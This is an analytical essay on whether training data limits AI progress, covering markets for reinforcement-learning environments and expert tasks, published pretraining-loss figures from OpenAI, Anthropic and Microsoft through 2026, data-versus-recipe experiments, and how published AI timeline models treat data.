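By 2026, selling training tasks to AI developers had become a large business. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade these tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. These figures come from a report in The Information, summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About 91% of that revenue came from AI developers. By June, Mercor's sales were running at $2 billion a year, and it expected $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

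Estimates of spending on training environments alone differ widely. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and forecast three- to fivefold growth into 2026. The first figure was a plan, and the second covers only suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, so both may be right. Still, the actual total is uncertain by a factor of several.

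The spending figure for China needs similar caution. ChinaTalk wrote that American companies sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), this sum is what the six largest Chinese laboratories spend in a year on all kinds of work by American data-labelling firms, with no separate estimate for environments.

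Prices for single items give a better idea of what limits supply. According to SemiAnalysis, more than 35 companies sell environments. A copy of a website such as DoorDash, on which a model can practise placing orders, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Even 500 would cost only $10 million. In China, 硅星人Pro reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of one office task.

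Expert time is the expensive part. Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the first half of the year. At an assumed average of $100 an hour, that would buy 4.1 million hours, or the full-time work of about 4,000 people for six months. The world has many millions of lawyers, doctors and engineers, so the supply of ordinary professional skill is far from exhausted. Shortages are more likely in narrow specialities, especially where models match most specialists and only the best can still write tasks that are hard enough.

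Mechanize argues that developers should pay much more for each task. If an attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, 64 attempts cost $480, and a task used in five training runs takes $2,400 of compute. Saving a few hundred dollars on a bad task would then waste far more in compute. Mechanize sells environments, so it gains if developers accept the argument. Developers also probably pay less than $15 per million tokens, which would weaken the argument. The basic point still holds, because a task that costs more in compute than in expert time is worth making well.

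At $2,400 of compute per task, a developer spending a billion dollars would use up about 420,000 tasks. If its compute budget grew 5-fold the next year and each task still took $2,400, it would need 2.1 million. But tasks are getting longer. METR's November 2026 results put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If the tokens in an attempt grew in proportion, each task would use ten times as much compute within a year, and the developer would need fewer tasks than before, even with the larger budget.

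Each of those tasks would take longer to prepare. The best public models in METR's tests reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours. Paying one person to work through a 27-hour task, to check that it can be done and is graded fairly, would cost $2,700 at $100 an hour or $10,800 at the lawyers' rate. More compute therefore increases the demand for expert hours even when it doesn't increase the number of tasks.

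Buyers have also become more selective. According to 硅星人Pro, laboratories now calculate the return on what they buy, test whether a model gets worse without a given dataset, and blacklist suppliers whose data turn out to be bad. This suggests that good tasks are scarcer than tasks in general. The constraint has moved from text to good tasks, but it is looser, because laboratories can pay more people to make tasks and could not buy another 300 trillion tokens of good human writing at any price.

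### Environments built by models

Models could relax the constraint further by building the environments themselves. How much a model can help differs between the tools, the task and the grader. Copying a website is ordinary programming. To make a coding task, a model can break a working program and use the program's existing tests to check the repair. In the formal-mathematics system described in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a model wrote practice problems and the proof checker Lean did the grading.

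All these examples depend on a grader that already exists. When a model writes both the task and the grader, its mistakes about the subject can affect both, and nothing outside the model corrects them. For example, a model that can't identify what makes a contract safe to sign can't write a reliable test of whether another model has drafted a safe one.

There is little public evidence on how well model-built environments train frontier models, but there is some indirect evidence from companies that sell training data. 硅星人Pro reports claims that some suppliers sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement. If so, buyers cannot always distinguish it from expert work. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments, in July 2026. It also told investors that its gross margin, which was 33% in the second quarter, would reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Since most of its costs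 are payments to experts, the company seems to expect to need less human work for each dollar of sales. However, a projection made to raise money is weak evidence, and Mercor could also increase its margin by charging more.

### Do skills carry over to other work?

The number of environments developers need depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training. Amodei is much more hopeful about transfer than Patel is.

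One example of transfer, from SemiAnalysis, is o3's ability to work out where a photograph was taken by enlarging parts of it and reasoning about the details, which OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do. To do this, o3 combined skills it already had in a new way, such as using tools and checking its own reasoning. The answer can also be verified in principle, so the example is weak evidence about work that nobody can grade.

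Chetan Rane, who runs environments and agents at the data company Scale AI, said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work in early 2026, up from less than a quarter six months before. Rane, whose company has a wide view of the field, was cautious about how far skills transfer between activities. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are "fundamental limitations". He expected models from different laboratories to diverge as each company chose which activities to train. Scale AI sells tasks for one activity after another and would lose business if skills transferred freely, but buyers across the industry do purchase tasks this way.

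Tests on real work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 study that gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of task that models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's results would predict.

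These findings show a gap between models' performance on benchmarks and at work, which may have causes other than a lack of transfer. A model may fail at an employee's task because it lacks background that colleagues take for granted, or because the instructions were vague. Staff also tend to hand over harder work as models improve, which makes progress look slower. To test transfer cleanly, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model on two different sets of tasks and compare them on work that neither set included. Without such results for frontier models, the best interpretation is that transfer is real but partial, and strongest where the new work resembles the training tasks.

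Partial transfer matters less to some forecasts than to others. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments whose results a program can score. A forecast that AI will speed up its own development requires models to be good at this work first, and depends less on their skill with novels or contracts. A forecast of AI that can do almost any office job depends much more on transfer.

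### Will progress slow as reinforcement learning takes more compute?

Some forecasters saw the acceleration after 2024 as a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of developers' compute when they began to scale it up, so they could increase it much faster than their total budgets grew. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

Suppose that total compute grows 5-fold a year and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 35-fold a year at first and 5-fold a year afterwards. If each doubling brings a similar gain, as Amodei has said of Anthropic's tasks, annual progress from reinforcement learning falls by 55% after the first two years. Developers keep the gain from raising the share, which equals 2.4 years of normal growth in compute, but they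 can't repeat it.

One version of this forecast, from early 2026, was that METR's time horizon would return to its older pace of doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027. That hasn't happened so far. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half as long.

Anthropic's progress also shows no slowdown. METR estimated that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in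 October 2026* (2026).

METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may have made the same gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year or more later. Each company's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed once. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025.

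If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's slowdown may not have arrived yet. But the comment also describes OpenAI's trend as roughly straight after its break, and a short-lived boost should have begun to fade. More efficient methods may have kept the boost going. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably become substantially better at using compute efficiently in reinforcement learning since o1 and o3, but it stresses that there is little public data on how the method scales.

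The 2026 results are also hard to interpret because pretraining improved. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026. Gains from reinforcement learning could have slowed while better pretraining made up the difference. The evidence contradicts the forecast that overall progress would slow in 2026, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone could have sustained the same rate of progress.

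### How pretraining affects what reinforcement learning can reach

The table of success rates gives a reason to expect better pretraining to help. If a model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts, less than 1% of groups of 64 attempts are usable. If better pretraining raises its success rate to 1%, almost half are. The developer can then train the model on the same tasks with about a seventieth as many attempts, and can also use tasks that were previously too hard.

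Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly regards pretraining as the step that creates a model's latent abilities, and reinforcement learning as one of several ways to bring them out. By his account, GPT-4 could already reason productively in steps, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. The company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before the breakthroughs at a loss of about 0.76.

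That is suggestive, because the problems stayed broadly the same while the pretrained model changed. But OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning that year, and it has not published a comparison that applies the same later training to an older and a newer pretrained model. OpenAI also wants laboratories to adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development, so it has an interest in showing that loss matters.

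The earlier record shows how far reinforcement learning can go without much improvement in pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses although almost three years separated them. GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The comparison may hide some progress in pretraining, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a tokenizer that packs more text into each token raises the loss per token. Even so, most of the 26 points must have come from later training and longer reasoning.

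Developers can also substitute reinforcement learning for some pretraining. According to Faisal, Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining alone could push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. They would do this only if it worked reasonably well. A shortage of text would create a similar incentive, and for tasks with reliable graders it would probably increase the compute developers need more than it reduced their models' ability.

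Reinforcement learning substitutes less well for text as a source of knowledge. A model can't learn from a grade about a rare disease or an obscure programming library that its training text never mentioned, although it can look such things up if it has learned to use a search engine. Pretraining can also improve without more text. OpenAI attributes its recent improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. A shortage of text would limit reinforcement learning only if it kept developers from improving their pretrained models in these other ways.

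## What the record of pretraining from 2022 to 2026 shows

If human text had begun to run short, the pretraining loss of new models should have fallen more slowly than before. Developers kept these figures secret for most of this period, so outsiders had to judge from leaks and the quality of each release. OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures in late 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years, which fits the reports of a slowdown, but fell steeply in 2026, when there was little more human text than before.

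### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion had matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training, but some researchers at the company thought it was no more reliable than GPT-4 at coding. The Information named the dwindling supply of good text as one cause and said OpenAI had trained Orion partly on the output of its earlier models.

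Sutskever told Reuters in the same week that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest Claude model was late. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for its next model, and that both had disappointed. The company was now paying people to write new code and solve mathematics problems for the model to learn from. The Journal estimated that a thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. The training set Meta had used for Llama 3 was 15,000 times as large.

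OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" that would not crush benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that OpenAI had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as for GPT-4, and found everything a little better in ways that were hard to point to. He asked his followers to compare GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 blind on five prompts, and most preferred GPT-4's answers on four of them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July.

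### Data, chips or cheaper gains elsewhere

The best evidence that OpenAI was short of data comes from the people who trained GPT-4.5. In a video OpenAI published in April 2025, Alex Paino, one of the project's leaders, said that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that the company was now much more limited by some kinds of data. Daniel Selsam, who worked on data efficiency, expected data to become the bottleneck because compute was growing so much faster. Altman added that compute no longer constrained the best models OpenAI could produce.

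Two months earlier, however, Altman had said that OpenAI was "out of GPUs" and could not offer GPT-4.5 to all its paying customers at once. The two statements are compatible, because training a model and running it for millions of people are separate demands on the same chips. A company that has enough chips to train a very large model but too few to run it for all its customers has little reason to train an even larger one, however much text it has.

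Reinforcement learning also offered a better return than larger pretraining runs. OpenAI released o3 two months after GPT-4.5 and charged about a quarter as much per output token. o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite having a slightly higher pretraining loss. A laboratory that could get such gains from an existing pretrained model would have good reason to delay its next big pretraining run.

Each explanation implies a different forecast. A shortage of text would have affected every developer, since they all draw on the same web, and it would have lasted. A shortage of chips would have ended when new data centres opened. If developers had found cheaper gains elsewhere, pretraining would have stalled while capabilities kept improving, and developers would have returned to it once those gains dwindled. The loss figures published in 2026 help distinguish between these explanations.

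### OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase that it had held out of their training. It chose this test because it is the one OpenAI relies on most to track pretraining. Selsam had explained in the 2025 video that such code makes a good test because it is not on the internet, so a model is unlikely to have seen it.

The table combines OpenAI's figures, figures from Kaplan's article as reported by IT之家, and one figure from Microsoft. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the correct next token.

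| Model | Release | Loss on OpenAI's code | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 2026 | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

OpenAI does not name the model at 0.76 in its text, but the labels on its graph suggest that the model is GPT-6.2 or an internal model built on the same pretraining.

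The loss had hardly changed by GPT-5.2, in December 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had a year earlier. Between those two models, OpenAI built its products on smaller pretrained models, and the loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI has an unreleased model with an even lower loss and expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the mean probability would reach 50%.

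There was a slowdown in pretraining, and the reports of late 2024 were broadly right about OpenAI, but people who took them as a sign that AI progress was stalling were wrong. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates the shift to faster growth in benchmark scores to April 2024, in the middle of the slowdown.

### METR's fit and its limits

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model, and joined them at the date that best matched the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would have taken six and a half years to fall from GPT-4o's level to 0.76.

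A scaling law predicts the opposite for steady growth in compute. With the exponents in the worked example, five times as much compute closes a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor, so each year's improvement should be a quarter smaller than the last. Something other than the usual growth in compute must have changed.

The sevenfold ratio is less certain than the change itself. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR puts the ratio anywhere from about 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend. The earlier slope is close to zero, so a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. A single line also fits the years before 2026 poorly, because the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released only months apart, and then hardly changed. Over the whole four years it fell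 by about 0.06 a year, so the recent pace is roughly two and a half times the long-run average. A forecaster who extrapolates the 2026 slope would expect OpenAI to go from 0.76 to its next window in five or six months. At the long-run average, it would take 12 to 16 months.

Capability scores do not show a matching break. METR compared OpenAI's losses with the Epoch index and an index of its own, and neither index accelerates in early 2026. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5. Models differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning, and getting better at this raises benchmark scores but does not change the loss much. If OpenAI relied more on that skill before 2026 and more on pretraining afterwards, the scores could rise steadily while the loss moved in steps. METR presents this as a hypothesis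 and has reviewed the note less closely than its reports.

The explanation fits the evidence from open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that reasoning models with the same pretraining loss gained about half as many points a year as the best open models did overall.

### Anthropic's and Microsoft's figures

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026. Techkoll reports that METR interprets it as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Because the companies used different test data, only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the levels.

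The difference in shape is strong evidence against a general shortage of text as the main cause of OpenAI's flat years. Anthropic had access to the same web and no known source of human text that OpenAI lacked. Anthropic had flat stretches too, but they were short. The three Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025, for example, had nearly the same loss. Google has not published its losses, but when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said that pretraining had delivered as large a jump over Gemini 2.5 as the team had ever seen. He was promoting Google's product, but his claim is also some evidence against a general shortage.

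Anthropic's figures also suggest that it improved its models partly by getting more out of each FLOP, through better methods, better data or both. Its loss fell even though most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and probably less compute than GPT-4.5.

A third developer, Microsoft, also has a result on OpenAI's own test. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, reported with OpenAI's permission that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the losses are comparable. Microsoft had only recently begun to train large models of its own, yet MAI-2 Base did much better than GPT-4.5, which had been one of the most expensive models in the world less than two years earlier.

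### Why OpenAI's loss fell in 2026

The simplest explanation is that two years of delayed work arrived together. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report. According to gw, it was widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to apply its improved methods to a much bigger run.

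Other reports fit this account. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was fixing problems in its pretraining with a model code-named Garlic and preparing to use the lessons on a larger one. The chips were also on their way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had expected a single AI company to have a completed gigawatt data-centre campus in 2026, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas.

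A rough calculation suggests that the backlog could be large enough. Suppose that OpenAI's pretraining compute stayed flat for two years and then caught up with the trend of 5-fold annual growth, a 25-fold increase, and that better methods added a factor of 6.25 by accumulating at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Villalobos and colleagues cite. Effective compute would then be 156 times as large, which closes 59% of the distance to the floor with the exponents in the worked example. A fall from 0.904 to 0.76 would put the floor for OpenAI's code at about 0.66, just below the range that OpenAI expects to reach next. Those exponents come from web text and may not hold for code, but the result doesn't rule out the explanation.

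With the same floor, GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o would be equivalent to only a doubling of effective compute, and this estimate hardly changes if the floor is anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. That is a small gain for a much larger model. Better methods in GPT-4o may explain some of the shortfall, but most of GPT-4.5's extra compute seems to have had little effect. Possible reasons include a shortage of the right data and problems in the training run.

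OpenAI's account is close to gw's. It emphasises research and compute and gives automation a smaller part, although AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. METR thinks AI help with research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Such help is less likely to explain the start of OpenAI's acceleration, because the research behind Spud went back to 2024, when AI systems could do much less of the work. It may matter more from now on. OpenAI thinks a rapid succession of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

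### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

The test set is small, but all the models predict the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample affects them all alike. A fall of 16% from one model to another is therefore unlikely to be chance.

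The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o matters more for the early part of the graph. If each token in the newer tokenizer covers 5% more of this code and OpenAI did not correct for it, GPT-4o's 0.904 corresponds to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The graph would then understate early progress, but this could not explain the break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

The hardest possibility to rule out is that OpenAI's models improved more on its internal code than on other text. Laboratories now train far more on programming than they did in 2023, because they sell coding agents. The internal codebase may also contain a growing amount of AI-written code, which newer models would easily predict if they had trained on similar output. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which trained on so little code that their scores on it would be a poor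 guide to their general ability.

Microsoft's 0.819 shows that the improvement isn't limited to OpenAI's models, which makes an accidental leak of the test code a less likely explanation, although Microsoft also sells coding tools. Losses on ordinary prose from the same series of models would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published them.

### What the losses reveal about data

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026. The supply of human text grows by a few percent a year at most, so if it had held OpenAI back in 2024 and 2025, the limit would still have been there in 2026. Even without details of the training data, the timing implies that either text had not been the binding limit or OpenAI found a way around it.

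Outside estimates put GPT-4's training set at about 13 trillion tokens. Compute-optimal training with 25 times as much compute needs five times as much text, or 65 trillion tokens, which is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of human text. Heavy overtraining would raise the figure, but OpenAI could plausibly have made the whole improvement over GPT-4 with human text and a few passes over the best of it.

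It could equally have relied on synthetic data. No leading laboratory has published the data mixture of its largest models, and nobody can tell from the loss where the training text came from. OpenAI's explanation mentions research and compute but not data, and "research" could easily include better filtering, rewriting and the generation of new text. Synthetic data can also have a large effect on the kind of test OpenAI used. In the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, adding rewrites cut the loss on computer code by 37%, but their original text contained very little code, so OpenAI had less to gain. Still, a change in the mixture could account for a good part of a 16% fall.

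To measure the contribution of data, a laboratory would have to train the same model design on its 2023 data and its 2026 data, with equal compute. No laboratory has published such a test for a frontier model, though two outsiders have run small-scale versions.

### How much of the progress came from data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of recipe and dataset. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the other settings. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was from OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was Ultra-FineWeb,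 which was filtered with a classifier trained to pick out pages that improve a model.

Losses can't be compared fairly between models trained on different kinds of text, so Patel and Han used the average score on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce noise. For each improvement, they worked out how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score.

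At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. A model that added separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two gains were nearly independent, and a new dataset helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one.

Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large as the gain from recipes. But efficiency gains multiply, so doublings are a better way to compare them. Data contributed 3.6 doublings and recipes 1.9, so data accounts for about two thirds of the progress. Together they come to a 44-fold gain over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, somewhat below the 2.5-fold a year that Villalobos and colleagues cite.

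The largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, and there are good reasons to expect a different split at Grok 4's scale. Patel and Han point out that many new designs were valuable mainly for making huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. A test on small models does not measure that benefit. Small models also have little capacity, so they benefit most from careful data selection. Larger models can learn from poorer text, as Mohri and colleagues found, and strict filtering would force a developer to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. The choice of benchmarks may also inflate the measured gains from data, because developers of recent datasets often select pages that improve scores on such tests.

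The experiment also had no shortage of text, since compute-optimal training at 10^19 FLOP takes about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 dataset contains. The 12-fold gain therefore comes from the quality of the text rather than the quantity. That makes it more relevant to the data wall, because it shows how much developers gained by choosing better pages from a web that grew slowly. Once a developer has found the best pages, however, further gains have to come from new text or from rewriting old text.

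Their main inference from this is that the chief driver of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data adds little, because nobody is producing another internet and curating a fixed collection can improve it only so much. They did not test synthetic data and have no particular reason to expect it to fail. They also don't regard pretraining as decisive for AI progress as a whole, since so many recent gains came from elsewhere.

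A stall in data improvements would slow progress only moderately, because most of the growth in effective compute comes from compute itself. On their figures, better data multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 a year and better recipes by about 1.24. If compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, losing the gain from data would cut the growth of effective compute from 9.4-fold to 6.2-fold a year, and each further step would take 23% longer. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, each step would take 37% longer. Both estimates assume that developers still have enough text to match their compute. If text also ran short, the delay would be longer and would grow with each step.

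## How published AI timelines have treated data

Most published timelines contain no figure for the supply of training data. Some forecasters estimate how much data a very capable model would need and assume that developers will find it. Others count better data as part of general software progress, or extrapolate test scores without considering which inputs produced them. The main exception is Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling, which compares the supply of data with that of power and chips.

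### Data as a reason to need more compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would affect the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimate on biological anchors, quantities such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. Her median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a comparison of forecasting methods by the AI Futures Project.

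For a model about as powerful as a brain, Cotra calculated training compute roughly as

F × H × K × P^0.8

where F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, P is its number of parameters and K is a constant. K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples it needs. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes on average to find out whether a change in the model's behaviour was an improvement. In text prediction this takes about a second, because the next token shows at once whether the guess was right. In running a company it could take months.

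Cotra considered short horizons of up to 1,000 seconds, medium ones of up to a million and long ones of up to a billion. A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much compute. That increase takes seven and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the pace Cotra assumed. In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040, partly because training on short horizons seemed more plausible than before.

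Data therefore has a large effect on the date, but only through the compute needed to process it. Cotra did not model a limit on the supply of data. With a horizon of a million seconds, each training example is nearly 12 days of experience, and somebody would have to build environments where a model could gather it. The exponent of 0.8 also predates the Chinchilla law, under which data grows in proportion to model size. When a model grows a thousandfold, data grows four times as much under Chinchilla as under Cotra's exponent. The formula then requires four times the compute, which adds another year and a half at the same growth rate.

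Tom Davidson's compute-centred model of 2023 starts from a similar estimate of the compute needed for AGI and adds the effect of AI systems automating AI research. Davidson divided research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Automation speeds up research, which raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute. With Davidson's own settings, the model put AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for the faster progress since its publication gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model, which has the same basic structure, puts AGI in 2034.

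Davidson's model doesn't treat data separately. Better filtering of web text counts as software efficiency, and running out of text changes nothing in the model. A user can imitate a shortage by raising the compute that AGI requires. If effective compute grows 9.4-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han's experiments suggest, a tenfold higher requirement delays AGI by about a year. That treats the shortage as a one-off increase in required compute, so it can't represent a limit that becomes more severe as compute grows.

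### Epoch AI's comparison of four limits

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. One constraint is latency, the minimum time data takes to pass through a model and between chips, which limits how much training developers can fit into a few months.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, central estimate |
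|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Data | 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |

Power was the tightest constraint, allowing a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The central estimate for data allowed a run ten times larger still, but it was far less certain, with a range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, or runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. At the bottom of that range, data becomes the tightest constraint, and the largest possible run is less than a third of the size that power allows.

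The ranking depends on two assumptions. The first is that images, video and audio would add substantially to text. If a developer had only the 300 trillion tokens of human text in the worked example, the data limit would be about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, a seventh of the power limit. The second is that developers would train at the compute-optimal ratio. At 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the central estimate for data drops from 2 × 10^30 to 10^29 FLOP, also below the power limit. The data limit could also be higher than estimated, because Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range and thought it might add a great deal.

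The study shows when a timeline forecaster can ignore data, though it does not forecast when AI will reach any level of capability. By the compute-optimal formula, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. If the supply exceeds that, more data would not allow a larger run in 2030, because power would still limit its size.

### AI 2027 and its successor

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, became one of the best-known forecasts of rapid progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a volunteer on the project, coding agents in the scenario become good enough in 2027 to accelerate AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around mid-year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

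The scenario covers data as part of its story. A fictional company pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. Copies of its AI then write large amounts of synthetic training data, which the company filters for quality. The scenario assumes that this works. The timeline model behind it extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete and had no setting for data, so a reader who doubted that synthetic data would work could not use the model to see how much later the milestones would come.

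The group replaced that model in December 2025 with one whose main early milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. The new model also represents limits on compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With Eli Lifland's median settings, these and other changes moved a closely related milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. None of the main reasons for the change concerned data.

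According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, its new model implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. If algorithmic progress speeds up fivefold, so does progress in data. This is reasonable for methods of filtering and rewriting text, which researchers develop by running experiments. It is much less reasonable for recordings of experts at work, because faster AI research doesn't shorten the time a person needs to do a 27-hour task.

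With Lifland's settings, the model's median was late 2030, but he gave mid-2032 as his overall view, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and for data bottlenecks, which it doesn't include. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least if synthetic data proved hard to rely on fully. He didn't say how much of the difference was due to each reason, so data could account for anywhere from none to all of the roughly 18 months. Even 18 months is small compared with other uncertainties in the model. Changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of task length becomes easier than the last, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

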